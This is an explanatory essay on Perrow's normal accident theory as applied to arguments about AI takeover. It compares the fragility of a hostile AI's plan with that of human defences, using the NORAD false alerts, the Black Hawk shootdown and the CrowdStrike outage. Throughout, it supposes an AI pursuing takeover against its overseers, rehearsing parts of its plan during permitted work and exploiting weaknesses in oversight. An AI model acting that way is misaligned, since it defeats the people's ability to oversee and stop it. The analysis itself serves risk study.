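# Do normal accidents weaken human defences against AI as much as they weaken an AI's plans?

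## What is a normal accident, and how did it become an argument about AI?

A normal accident happens when several small failures interact in a way nobody foresaw, in a system whose structure makes such accidents likely over time. The American sociologist Charles Perrow developed the idea after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that the usual engineering remedy of adding more warnings and safeguards fails because complexity makes some failures inevitable. He called these accidents "normal" because they come with the design, even though they are rare. He also used the name "system accident".

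The theory now bears on a dispute about artificial intelligence. Some people who doubt that an AI could overpower humanity make the complexity argument, which is that any plan to do so would be so complex, and would leave so little room for error, that it would probably fail by accident. The symmetry claim is the reply that the same reasoning counts equally against human defences: the institutions, security systems, coordinated responses, and alignment and oversight measures that could keep a hostile AI from reaching its goal. Alignment measures are techniques meant to give an AI system the aims its developers intend, and oversight measures are ways of watching, testing, restricting or stopping the system, whatever its aims. Both arguments are based on Perrow's work, and both are easy to overstate without a clear idea of what he claimed.

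### Complexity and coupling

Perrow sorts systems by two properties. One is interactive complexity, the degree to which parts of a system can affect one another in unplanned ways that its operators cannot see or quickly understand. Chemical plants have a lot of it. Engineers use waste heat from one stage to warm an earlier one, so a problem in the later stage can spread back to the earlier one, where nobody is looking for it. An assembly line has very little, because when a machine breaks down, everyone can see what has stopped and why. *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow's later encyclopedia entry, lists signs of interactive complexity, including feedback loops, parts that sit close together, and instruments that measure conditions only indirectly.

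Tight coupling is a lack of slack between parts, so that a failure in one part spreads to the next before anyone can step in. In a tightly coupled system, the steps must follow a fixed order, nobody can delay them, and only one method will reach the goal. Where coupling is loose, people can improvise. The degree of coupling can change. Air traffic control, for example, became more loosely coupled once technology made separation rules and narrow air lanes feasible.

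Because a system can have either property without the other, Perrow could draw a chart with four corners.

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Tight coupling | Dam | Nuclear plant |
| Loose coupling | Assembly line | University |

When a dam fails, nobody can stop the water, but people can understand what happened. A university is full of unexpected interactions, but it can recover from them because another teacher can take a class and a dean can reverse a bad decision. A nuclear plant has both problems, since its failures interact in ways its operators do not understand and the effects spread while they are still working out what happened. Perrow's chart also includes military early warning, which is itself a defence.

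Most accidents, including most of the terrible ones, are component failure accidents rather than normal accidents. A part breaks or somebody makes a plain mistake, and the damage follows a path that people could have foreseen. Perrow considers these accidents preventable and vastly more common than normal accidents. He puts Chernobyl, the *Challenger* disaster and the Bhopal gas leak in this class because designers, managers and workers had all made large, avoidable mistakes. In a normal accident, also called a system accident, the operators could easily have handled each failure if it had come alone, and in the purest case nobody did anything seriously wrong.

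Three Mile Island is the standard example. At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, according to the US nuclear regulator's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, the main pumps stopped sending water to the steam generators, and the turbine and then the reactor shut down automatically. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened to lower it but stuck open. The control room indicator showed the valve closed because, as Perrow explains in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), it registered only the signal sent to the valve, not the valve's position. No instrument measured the water covering the core, so the operators inferred it from the level in a connected tank, the pressurizer. That level was rising, and they had been trained not to let the tank fill, so they cut back the emergency cooling water while coolant was pouring out of a valve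 they believed was shut. More than half the core melted. Perrow counts four interacting failures, three of which had happened before and one of which was in a newly installed safety device. The two million people nearby received, on average, about a sixth of the radiation dose from a chest X-ray.

Near misses like this led Perrow to the more hopeful view that catastrophes are hard to produce for much the same reason that system accidents are rare: the right conditions must all occur together. After Bhopal, where the leak killed at least 4,000 people, the US government counted 17 releases in the United States over twenty years with the same catastrophic potential. None caused a comparable disaster, because the other conditions were missing. Engineers have disputed the gloomier half of the theory, and Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*,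 call it unnecessarily pessimistic.

### From reactors to AI

Earlier applications of Perrow's theory to AI treated the AI system as the thing that has the accident, like a nuclear plant. Maas (2018), in *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'*, argued that many AI systems are opaque, fast and tightly coupled, and that competition pushes their operators to accept more risk. Williams and Yampolskiy (2021) also used the theory to assess the risks of AI applications. Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, judged the AI of the time complex but not yet tightly coupled. They expected it to become tightly coupled as well, like a nuclear plant, as developers connected models to one another and to machinery such as cars. (They also describe Chernobyl as a normal accident, which Perrow himself denied.) These works are all concerned with AI that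 does harm by accident, whereas in the complexity argument the AI intends harm and the accident happens to its plan.

### The complexity argument

The argument usually circulates in pieces. Its advocates draw on military theory, chaos theory and ordinary experience of software more than on Perrow, but their points combine with his into five premises and a conclusion:

1. To overpower humanity, an AI would have to carry out a plan with many steps, several of them very hard.
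2. Those steps depend on people, machines and institutions that the AI cannot fully observe, predict or control.
3. The AI has flaws of its own, especially in tasks for which nobody trained it.
4. The steps are tightly coupled, because secrecy and speed leave little room to pause or start again.
5. Systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled sooner or later have accidents that nobody foresaw.
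6. So the plan would probably fail by accident, whatever the skill of the humans opposing it.

*The bullseye framework*, a forum post by a computational physicist who writes as titotal, makes this argument most clearly. By the post's count, one well-known takeover scenario, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky offers as a lower bound, needs four or five "wildly difficult" steps, including inventing nanofactories from scratch. The post also argues that because all complex software has bugs and all humans have mental flaws, we should by default expect an AI to have them too. Developers will fix the faults that spoil its ordinary work, but they will have far fewer chances to find those that would appear only in an attempt to conquer the planet. Some steps would also be impossible to work out by calculation alone, so the AI would have to experiment, which takes time and which people might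 notice.

Adam Elkus's *AI Can't Beat Stupid* (The New Atlantis, 2023) emphasises the other people an AI's plan would depend on. Elkus builds his argument on "friction", the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz's term for the difficulties a plan meets in practice, such as false reports, broken equipment and subordinates with interests of their own. His example is the invasion of Ukraine, which Vladimir Putin planned in near isolation, relying on informants, spies and officers who told him what he wanted to hear. An AI without a body would depend on intermediaries in the same way. The argument is persuasive for a plan that needs people to carry it out, but it is weaker the more of the plan machines can carry out. Elkus grants that his objections do not decisively refute the takeover scenarios.

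The argument depends heavily on its fourth premise, tight coupling, because the chance to retry failed steps can make a long plan likely to succeed. A plan with ten independent steps, each with a 90 per cent chance of success, succeeds about 35 per cent of the time (0.9¹⁰). If the planner can retry each step once, each step succeeds 99 per cent of the time and the whole plan about 90 per cent. Perrow's theory gives a reason to expect more failures than this, since it concerns failures that interact. Faults that the planner could handle one at a time may combine, and an estimate that treats each step separately will miss those combinations.

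### Unpredictable does not mean bound to fail

Discussions of the complexity argument often run together two claims: that nobody can predict some outcomes, and that complex systems fail. The claim about prediction comes from chaos theory. In a chaotic system, as Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, explain, uncertainty grows exponentially with time. If the uncertainty at the start is δ₀, then after a time t it is roughly

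δ(t) = δ₀ e^(t/τ),

where τ, the Lyapunov time, is a property of the system. A forecast becomes useless when the error reaches some limit Δ, which happens at t = τ ln(Δ/δ₀). Because of the logarithm, better measurement buys very little. A thousandfold gain in precision extends the forecast by τ ln 1000, or about seven Lyapunov times. The same two researchers, in AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), put the Lyapunov time for chaotic activity in neurons at typically under a second. For whatever in human behaviour depends on such activity, a thousandfold gain is worth less than seven seconds of foresight, and no amount of intelligence changes that.

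AI Impacts argues against a particular kind of story about hostile AI, in which an AI confined to a box makes one well-chosen remark and sets off a long chain of consequences, all foreseen, that ends in nanofactories. Chaos makes that story absurd, but it does not rule out a plan that adjusts to events as they happen. A pinball player cannot calculate where the ball will be after several bounces, yet a machine could still beat a human at pinball by reacting faster or by keeping the ball away from the most chaotic parts of the board. AI Impacts also points out that any planner has a reason to prefer designs with less chaos, and it thinks humans aided by narrow AI are unlikely to be able to compete effectively with a superintelligence. Its work supplies part of the second premise but does not establish the conclusion.

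A system can fail without being chaotic. Sixteen months before the Three Mile Island accident, the regulator received a report in which an engineer at another utility, the Tennessee Valley Authority, had described the accident's dynamics, so it was not unpredictable in the way next month's weather is. The operators went wrong because their instruments misled them and they had no time to discover this. The difference matters when the planner is a very capable AI, because chaos limits every predictor alike, whereas interactive complexity depends on what the operators can see and quickly understand. A system that baffles human operators may be less complex, in Perrow's sense, for a better operator. Anyone who bases the complexity argument on Perrow therefore has to show that the plan would baffle the AI too.

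### Does the argument prove too much?

The premises are about as plausible for humans as for an AI. Human plans have many steps and depend on other people, and the planners have flaws. Yet armies have conquered countries and engineers have landed people on the Moon, so an argument that rules out such successes is too strong. AI Impacts' claim that chaos makes human behaviour unpredictable has a similar problem, since people do sometimes predict one another. AI Impacts responds by narrowing the claim to certain aspects of behaviour, and the complexity argument needs to be narrowed in a similar way.

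Part of the problem with the argument is that an accident can be bound to happen sooner or later without being likely during any one plan. In 1981, Perrow expected about sixteen more serious accidents or near accidents in the next four hundred reactor-years of American nuclear power. That is one for every 25 years a plant runs, or roughly a 1 in 300 chance in any given month. This rate is alarming for an industry, but it is not much of an obstacle to someone who needs one plant to work for a month. An AI's takeover plan might be far more fragile than a reactor, but the theory of normal accidents does not show that it is.

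The argument survives only as a claim about certain kinds of plan. People succeed at complicated undertakings when they can rehearse, have slack, and survive their failures. An AI attempting a takeover might have few of these advantages. It would have no precedent to study, rehearsal would risk discovery, and one visible failure could be its last. *The bullseye framework* emphasises this last point, describing a failed attack as a "warning shot" that leads people to watch AI systems more closely and makes the next attempt harder. An attempt that is novel, long, secret and unforgiving of error therefore has a fair chance of going wrong in ways its planner never imagined. This is some comfort, but not against an AI that finds a short plan or is patient enough to build in slack, as a competent planner would try to do.

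### The symmetry claim

The reply keeps the form of the argument and changes its subject:

1. To stop a hostile AI, humans would have to operate defences with many parts, several of them very hard to get right.
2. Those parts depend on people, machines and institutions that no defender can fully observe, predict or control.
3. The defenders and their tools have flaws, especially in situations for which nobody trained or tested them.
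4. In an emergency the parts are tightly coupled, because a false reading or a late decision in one reaches the next before anyone can correct it.
5. Systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled sooner or later have accidents that nobody foresaw.
6. So human defences would probably fail by accident at some point, whatever the skill of the AI opposing them.

This is closer to Perrow's own subject than the complexity argument is. Perrow wrote that normal accidents grow with the complexity of a system, "including the complexity added by the safety features". At Three Mile Island so many alarms were sounding that the operators had to turn some off. Another warning had also gone astray, besides the one from the other utility. In September 1977 operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had made the same mistake with the emergency cooling water, and escaped damage partly because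 the reactor was running at about nine per cent of capacity. An engineer at the company that built both reactors wrote a memo urging it to alert other plants, but the memo passed from office to office and the company sent it out only after Three Mile Island. Maas extends the point about safety features to AI, where monitoring software, automatic fail-safes and tripwires are further parts that can fail unnoticed or react in ways nobody anticipated.

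The essay in The New Atlantis argues that friction would help protect humanity from an AI mastermind, but one of its examples is evidence that friction also weakens human defences. To show how hard it is to make people follow a plan, it cites the American public health community, which for all its expertise failed badly to get people to wear masks during the Covid-19 pandemic. That plan was a defence against a virus, and human waywardness got in its way.

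One can also object that the symmetry claim proves too much. People run hazardous systems for years without catastrophe, so defences that are prone to accidents will not necessarily have one when they are needed. The two arguments can also share a form without being equally strong, because even if every premise holds for both, the plan may have much less slack than the defence, or much more.

The question has three possible answers. The effects may cancel out, if accidents reduce the AI's chance of carrying out its plan by about as much as they reduce the humans' chance of stopping it. Normal accidents would then be no reason for hope or alarm. Complexity may favour the AI, if it can pick a simple plan and choose when to act, while the defenders have to keep a large, interconnected system working every day. Or complexity may favour the defenders, if a takeover needs a long series of steps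 to go right, while the defence needs only one safeguard to work and somebody to act on what it catches.

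## Are human defences the kind of system that has normal accidents?

Some human defences, including warning networks, air patrols and security software, have had accidents roughly of the kind Perrow described. But a hostile AI would get through mainly when a defence failed to respond to an attack, so the symmetry claim needs accidents of that kind. Most of the best-documented accidents are false alarms and mistaken attacks, in which the defence acted when there was no attack. These are still relevant because they show where such systems have slack and where they have none, and because people may stop believing a defence that keeps raising false alarms.

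### The false missile warnings at NORAD

NORAD, the joint air defence command of the United States and Canada, watches for missiles heading towards North America. Around 1980 its computers in Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado, sent their results to the Pentagon's command centre, to a reserve centre and to Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the nuclear bombers. The designers had allowed for error. Satellites detected the heat of a missile's engine and radars then tracked the missile, so officers could check one against the other. Officers also had to go through three levels of conference call, and only the last brought in the president.

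On 9 November 1979, screens at all the main command posts showed a Soviet attack, with 1,400 missiles on their way by the National Security Archive's count. According to the Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), NORAD was testing software that simulated an attack, and the simulation somehow crossed into the live warning displays. Engineers could never reproduce the failure. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* repeats the more familiar story that a technician loaded a training tape by mistake, which *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* calls a distortion.

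NORAD launched ten fighters, and the president's airborne command post took off without the president. The test data ran for three minutes, according to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*, and NORAD needed eight minutes to be confident that no attack was under way. It helped that the radars detected nothing and that relations with Moscow were calm enough for officers to doubt the warning from the start. NORAD later moved its software testing to a separate site, at a cost of $16 million.

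At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a different fault made SAC's display show two missiles launched from submarines, Hart and Goldwater told the Senate in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980). Eighteen seconds later it showed more. SAC telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of any launch, but SAC also sent its bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles. The Pentagon's screen began to show a different attack. At one point it showed 220 missiles that had already landed, according to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Carter.

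Investigators traced the trouble to a 46-cent chip in the equipment that turned NORAD's results into messages. NORAD constantly tested its lines by sending the other command posts a message in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip changed some of the zeros to 2s at random. No software compared the outgoing message with the data behind it. NORAD's own screens received their data by another route, so the staff best placed to spot the error could not see it. The faulty chip would have done little harm without these other three conditions, one of which, the line test, was a safety check.

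The procedures then caused another interaction. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference, the second of the three levels, to close the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But such a conference also triggered preparations to protect the command posts, and the Pacific Command's airborne post took off after NORAD's commander had already confirmed that nothing was wrong.

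NORAD changed its software to catch a repeat. Three days later, staff were running the system in its old configuration to find the fault when the false missile warnings came back. The new check did not stop them, and SAC's crews started their engines again. Brown told Carter that the incidents had further weakened his confidence in the computers. According to the National Security Archive, NORAD could not make the suspected chip fail again in tests.

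The first precautions were very tightly coupled to the warning. A missile from a submarine could arrive within minutes, so SAC alerted its crews in under two minutes, before anyone had settled whether the data were real. There was much more slack between those precautions and a nuclear launch. Starting an engine is reversible, senior people still had to make several more decisions, and officers could consult sensor data that had not passed through the faulty equipment. They also noticed that the numbers followed no sensible pattern and differed from one command post to another.

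Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had in no way been close to nuclear war. However, GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), by the auditors who work for Congress, described the false messages as having nearly caused an international crisis. Some of the danger came from how the Soviet Union might respond. Journalists asked whether Soviet officers might read an American alert as preparation for an attack and raise their own alert, which could start a chain reaction. A Pentagon official could not assure them that this wouldn't happen. Two defences that each have slack may have much less when each reacts to the other.

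False indications also occurred daily. In 1979 officers held 1,544 routine conferences about sensor readings and another 78 about readings that might have meant a threat. From the start of 1979 to the time of the Senate report, they called only four threat assessment conferences, and they had never called a missile attack conference, the third level. People were filtering out almost everything the machines got wrong. The senators still asked whether the same people could have coped with a real attack that began amid stray data, and Brown worried that repeated false alarms might lead somebody to ignore a real one. Neither the senators nor Brown had evidence that this would happen, but it is how harmless false alarms could lead to a failure to defend.

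### The Black Hawk shootdown

In 1994 American fighters were patrolling northern Iraq to keep Iraqi aircraft away from the Kurds. On 14 April two F-15s shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters and killed all 26 people aboard. The weather was clear and an AWACS, a radar aircraft that directs other aircraft, was responsible for both flights. Leveson, Allen and Storey, in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, cite an official count of more than 130 mistakes. The main ones fit together as follows:

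1. The helicopters entered the no-fly zone before the fighters had searched it. They had permission, but nobody had told the fighter pilots about the exception.
2. The helicopters kept the radio frequency and identification code meant for flights outside the zone. Commanders had accepted the frequency as a safety measure, because Army radios lacked the fighters' anti-jamming equipment.
3. The AWACS controller for flights to and from the zone did not hand the helicopters over to the controller inside it. Helicopters usually stayed near the edge, and crews had probably stopped bothering with a handover that seemed inefficient.
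4. Mountains hid the helicopters from radar, and the symbol marking them disappeared from the AWACS screens.
5. The fighters picked them up and got no consistent electronic reply identifying them as friendly. The lead pilot twice reported an unknown contact, and nobody on the AWACS mentioned helicopters.
6. Each fighter made one pass, too fast and too far away for the pilots to see the markings. The lead pilot took the Black Hawks for Iraqi Hinds, which they resembled because of extra fuel tanks that his training photographs had not shown. When he asked the other pilot to confirm, he heard "tally two", which the other pilot later said meant only that he could see two helicopters.

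The commanders had tried to keep this system loosely coupled by writing rules to slow down any confrontation. An officer on the AWACS also had the authority to stop the fighters. But the F-15 pilots did not report to him as the rules required, and they fired before anyone above them could step in. The delay that would have saved the helicopters depended on the pilots choosing to wait.

This may not have been a normal accident. GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997) emphasises indiscipline. Officials told the auditors that they saw no reason for the pilots' haste, and one suggested that rivalry with F-16 pilots might explain it. A week earlier, F-15 pilots had at first ignored an instruction to break off from an Iraqi aircraft. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff blamed a series of avoidable errors and the failure of safeguards. In Perrow's terms, that sounds more like a component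 failure accident than a system accident.

In *Friendly Fire*, Scott Snook attributed the accident to "practical drift", the slow separation of practice from written procedure. ISHN's *Practical drift and writing safety rules* describes this as a cycle. An organisation starts with rules for a tightly coupled situation. Most days are loosely coupled, so people find shortcuts that suit their own work, and the shortcuts do no harm. When the situation becomes tightly coupled again, each group depends on others to follow rules they have stopped following. Ladkin's *Comparing reliability predictions with reality* (2025) calls Snook's causal analysis "hopeless". But Leveson and her co-authors, using a different model of accidents, also found practice moving away from procedure. The AWACS crews' habit with helicopters was safe until the helicopters flew deep into the zone.

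For defences against AI, drift is the most worrying part of the argument. A rarely used emergency procedure can look sound on paper and go unnoticed for years while the people around it adapt to routine conditions. A long-running secret plan could also drift, particularly if it relied on many people or on separate AI systems that adapted to local conditions, but a short plan would have little time to do so.

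### The CrowdStrike outage

At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the American company CrowdStrike sent out an update that crashed computers its security software was meant to protect, which an attacker might have wanted to do. The software, Falcon, monitors computers for signs of intrusion. On Windows machines, part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can monitor almost everything but where an error can crash the whole machine. The update was one of the small files CrowdStrike regularly sent out, which described new kinds of attack for Falcon to detect.

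The company's root cause analysis, published that August, describes several faults that had to coincide. Months earlier, developers had defined a new type of detection rule with 21 inputs, but the code on customers' machines supplied only 20. Nobody noticed, because the tests and the early rules accepted any value for the last input and so never read it. The July file contained a rule that did need the last input, and when the program tried to read it, it went beyond the memory set aside for the inputs and crashed. Another tool should have caught the bad file before release, but its developers had also assumed that all 21 inputs would arrive. CrowdStrike sent this sort of file to all customers at once, without trying it on a small group first.

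The coupling was extremely tight. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but by then it had disabled about 8.5 million computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Many crashed again each time they restarted, so they could not stay online long enough to receive a correction. Technicians had to delete the file from each machine by hand, sometimes after finding a recovery key for an encrypted disk. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals, banks and emergency services lost systems they relied on.

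The harm did not spread beyond computers that shared the design. Falcon on Mac and Linux computers did not use the file, machines that were switched off during those 78 minutes were unaffected, and the affected computers were less than one per cent of all those running Windows. The missing input was arguably an ordinary programming error, and a basic check on memory would have prevented the crash. The error became a global event because it combined with the testing, the faulty release check and the simultaneous delivery. Customers were also paying partly for speed, since a new kind of attack can spread in minutes. CrowdStrike has since introduced staged releases, which are slightly slower.

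This case supports the symmetry claim most directly of the three. The accident left machines unusable and kept security staff busy for days, with no enemy involved. It is less clear whether an attacker could have benefited, because a computer that will not start is also hard to break into.

### Sagan and the high-reliability researchers

Perrow's critics could reply that careful organisations avoid such accidents, and some evidence supports them. In the 1980s researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, began to study US Navy aircraft carriers, air traffic control and the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant, which were all hazardous but had very few serious accidents. The researchers credited constant training, backups, quick feedback on decisions, and letting whoever knew most take charge in an emergency, whatever their rank. Roberts proposed that an organisation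 qualified as what became known as a high-reliability organisation if it could have had a catastrophe tens of thousands of times and did not.

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, tested the two theories against each other in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He chose American nuclear forces because they looked like a hard case for Perrow and the strongest case for high-reliability theory. They had been on alert for decades, with strict discipline and plenty of money, and had never started a nuclear war by accident. Sagan searched the records for close calls and found many, including some during the Cuban missile crisis that had remained almost unknown.

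One began late on 25 October 1962, when a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, saw a figure, probably a bear, climbing the fence. He shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm, which also rang at other bases in the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, somebody had wired the alarm wrongly, and it sounded the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. The crews knew that there would be no drills during the crisis, so they believed that war had begun. An officer drove onto the runway flashing his lights to stop them.

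Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory fitted the record better. He also thought that the armed forces learned less from close calls than high-reliability theory would predict. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his argument, officials preferred to blame a cheap chip or a person with the wrong tape rather than the design of the command system, and had persuaded themselves that the system was foolproof. He thought luck had played a part, too. If the false warnings of 1979 and 1980 had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a political crisis, officers might have been quicker to launch bombers, or worse.

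La Porte replied in 1994 in *A Strawman Speaks Up*. He objected that Sagan had turned field observations into a theory of accident prevention that the Berkeley group had never held. The group had described what some organisations did to run dangerous technology well, and had not promised that anyone who did the same would be safe. The reply is fair, but it concedes a good deal, because Perrow never denied that good management makes accidents rarer.

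The close calls are also inconclusive. Sagan read them as evidence that the system was dangerous, but somebody caught the error each time, as one would expect in a reliable organisation. To choose between these readings, we would need to know how often such errors get through, which is very hard to estimate with no accidental nuclear war on record. Some of the disagreement also comes from comparing different systems. Dulac and colleagues point out that air traffic control owes much of its safety to being designed with slack between aircraft, so its record is poor evidence that good organisation can overcome tight coupling.

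The Berkeley findings are of limited help to defenders against AI. The organisations studied became reliable by doing the same dangerous thing many thousands of times and quickly seeing what went wrong. Security teams get that kind of practice with ordinary intrusions but not with attempted AI takeovers, so no defence against a takeover could pass Roberts's test. An AI planning its first takeover would lack the practice too, although it might rehearse parts of the plan in simulation or during permitted work.

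### Three criticisms of Perrow

Complexity and coupling are hard to measure. GAO counted 84 computers and more than ten million software instructions in NORAD's system, but those counts don't show how many parts can affect one another unexpectedly, and there is no agreed unit for slack. Analysts therefore place systems on Perrow's chart by judgement, often after an accident has revealed hidden connections, and they may then call a system complex because it failed. This weakens both sides of the AI argument, because no one can show by measurement that a takeover plan is more or less complex than the defences against it. The claim that the two effects cancel out is also a guess, and it requires them to be about equal.

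The word "inevitable" also makes the theory hard to test, because thirty years without an accident cannot refute a prediction that one will happen sooner or later. A more useful version would give a rate, and there is some evidence of one for defences. NORAD's spokesmen told the Senate investigators that computers or communications equipment produced false data perhaps two or three times a year. GAO judged in 1981 that the failures of November 1979 and June 1980 had been preventable, but that sensors would keep misreading some real events because no system could cover all exceptions. In 1985 GAO testified that false events were still occurring.

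Past accidents therefore support the symmetry claim, while there are no past takeover attempts against which to test the complexity argument. But these accidents may weaken defences less than they appear to. A warning system that produces false data three times a year, for a few minutes each time, works almost all the time. Accidents alone would defeat it only if an attack arrived during one of those brief failures, or if the false alarms did lasting damage to people's trust in the system.

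Other critics argue that many disasters result from ordinary problems in management and procurement, which Perrow's theory leads people to overlook. NORAD's computers are a partial example. Eight contractors and four Air Force contract offices shared the work, the military leadership insisted on standard machines that did not meet NORAD's needs, and the programme ran five years late. Hart and Goldwater thought the purchasing rules were so slow that equipment was usually obsolete before anyone could use it. But GAO found no link between those rules and the false alerts, which it attributed to mistaken procedures and weak software checks.

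*Machine Failing*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, argues more broadly that Perrow's followers and the high-reliability school both start too late, when the armed forces are already using a system, although most of the important decisions about safety are made during design. Contractors often write military software in a fixed sequence of stages and hear from its users only near the end, when changes are expensive. The article's main evidence is four case studies, including one of the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. It also briefly describes a Patriot missile battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, that failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud in the last days of the 1991 Gulf War. The Scud killed 28 American soldiers. The battery's software kept time less accurately the longer it ran. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a correction, but they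 did not treat it as urgent because they doubted that anyone would run the computer for so long without restarting it.

At Dhahran, a defence failed to act during a real attack because of a known fault with an available remedy, which makes the case relevant to AI as well as to the dispute about procurement. If the critics are right, neglect alone can disable a defence, so the symmetry claim doesn't need Perrow's theory. But people can also fix neglected faults, and *Machine Failing* cites the software used in the 2021 Kabul airlift as evidence that working closely with users from the start reduces the risk.

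This criticism weakens the complexity argument more. If most failures come from poor management rather than complexity itself, a capable AI that designs, tests and uses its own tools could avoid many of them, because it wouldn't have to wait for a procurement office or depend on contractors who might misunderstand it. It could still overlook its own mistakes, and it would face the usual difficulties whenever it relied on people or on machines that others had built.

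### Five defences on Perrow's chart

The placements below are judgements based on the cases above and on how each defence generally works, and reasonable people could place several of them differently. Coupling in particular depends on the circumstances. Defences that must act within minutes are closest to the nuclear plant's corner of the chart, and those that can wait are further away, although waiting is itself risky against a fast attacker.

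| Defence | Interactions | Coupling | Reason for the placing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear warning | Complex | Tight up to the first alert, looser before a launch | Data pass through many computers and command posts in minutes, but people can check other sensors before doing anything irreversible |
| Automatic security software | Complex | Tight | It runs deep inside many different systems, and one update can reach millions of them before anyone notices a fault |
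| Joint incident response | Complex | Loose on ordinary days, tight in an emergency | Teams can improvise, but they depend on one another's procedures and may find the differences only under pressure |
| Regulation | Complex | Loose | Rules interact in unplanned ways, but officials can usually delay, amend or reverse them |
| Dispersed population | Mostly linear | Loose | Harm in one place need not reach another, except through shared supplies, networks or disease |

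## When does adding a safeguard make a defence safer?

Each of these defences can fail, but an attacker may have to get past several of them. Defence in depth means using several safeguards so that harm occurs only if all of them fail. It is the main reason to think that complexity might favour the defenders, but how much it helps depends on how often safeguards fail together.

### The Swiss cheese model

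The best-known picture of defence in depth is the British psychologist James Reason's Swiss cheese model. Larouzee (2020), in *Good and bad reasons*, lists Perrow among the writers whose ideas were circulating during the ten or so years Reason spent developing it. Reason (2000), in *Human error*, compares safeguards to slices of cheese. The slices include machinery such as alarms and automatic shutdowns, people such as pilots and surgeons, and procedures. Every slice has holes that keep opening, closing and moving, and harm usually gets through only when the holes in many slices line up.

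Reason gives two causes for the holes. Active failures are mistakes and rule violations by people in direct contact with the system, such as the Chernobyl operators who switched off one safety system after another. They usually weaken a defence only briefly. Latent conditions, such as the misleading valve indicator at Three Mile Island, come from earlier decisions by designers, managers and procedure writers, and can lie dormant for years. An operator's specific mistakes are hard to foresee, but people can look for latent conditions and correct them before an accident.

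*Hot cheese*, which proposes an alternative model, notes that critics find Reason's Swiss cheese model too simple and too static. For defences against AI, the main risk is that picturing safeguards as separate slices encourages people to assume that the holes in them are unrelated, when a single bad decision can put a hole in the same place in every slice.

### Independence and common causes

Suppose a defence has n safeguards, each of which fails with probability p. If the failures are independent, meaning that one failure doesn't make another more likely, all of them fail with probability pⁿ. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* illustrates this with a car that has separate brake circuits, each with a 1 in 10 chance of failing. Two circuits both fail 1 time in 100, and three all fail 1 time in 1,000.

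*When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) traces the engineering use of this idea to John von Neumann, who in 1956 was trying to build a reliable computer from thousands of unreliable vacuum tubes. He proposed giving the same data to several identical machines and accepting the majority's answer. Multiplying the failure probabilities of redundant units also lets engineers claim reliability that they could never measure. American regulators require that each safety-critical element of an airliner fail no more than once in a billion hours of use, and testing one unit for that long would take more than 100,000 years. The most impressive reliability figures therefore tend to depend on assuming that the units fail independently.

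Safeguards often fail together because one weakness or event affects them all, which is called a common-cause failure. In 1982 volcanic ash stopped all four engines of a British Airways 747 over the Indian Ocean, and the aircraft glided until they restarted. The industry had considered this so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat signs of it as an instrument fault. In 1996 the guidance computer of the Ariane 5 rocket and its identical backup shut down within milliseconds of each other because neither could handle a number that was too large. On one Lockheed airliner, the same maintenance staff had left the seals out of the oil lines on all three engines. CrowdStrike's update was also a common-cause failure, and it disabled millions of computers.

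To include them in the arithmetic, let c be the probability of an event that defeats both of two safeguards. When that event does not happen, the safeguards fail independently with probabilities p₁ and p₂. Then

P(both fail) = c + (1 − c) × p₁ × p₂.

If each safeguard fails 1 time in 100 and there is no common cause, both fail with probability 0.0001. A common cause with a probability of only 1 in 1,000 changes this to

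0.001 + 0.999 × 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0011,

which is eleven times as high. The common cause is ten times rarer than the failure of either safeguard on its own, but it accounts for about 91 per cent of the joint failures.

| Safeguards, each failing 1 time in 100 | Chance that all fail, no common cause | Chance that all fail, common cause of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.01 | 0.011 |
| Two | 0.0001 | 0.0011 |
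| Three | 0.000001 | 0.0010 |

The second safeguard is still well worth having, although it makes failure ten times rarer rather than a hundred times. A third adds almost nothing, because no number of safeguards can bring the chance of failure below c. It cuts that chance by about 9 per cent, whereas halving the chance of the common cause instead would cut it by about 45 per cent.

### Why more guards may give less security

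The table assumes that c stays the same as safeguards are added, but Scott Sagan argued that extra safeguards can themselves create common causes of failure. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Sagan (2004) gave three reasons why this could backfire.

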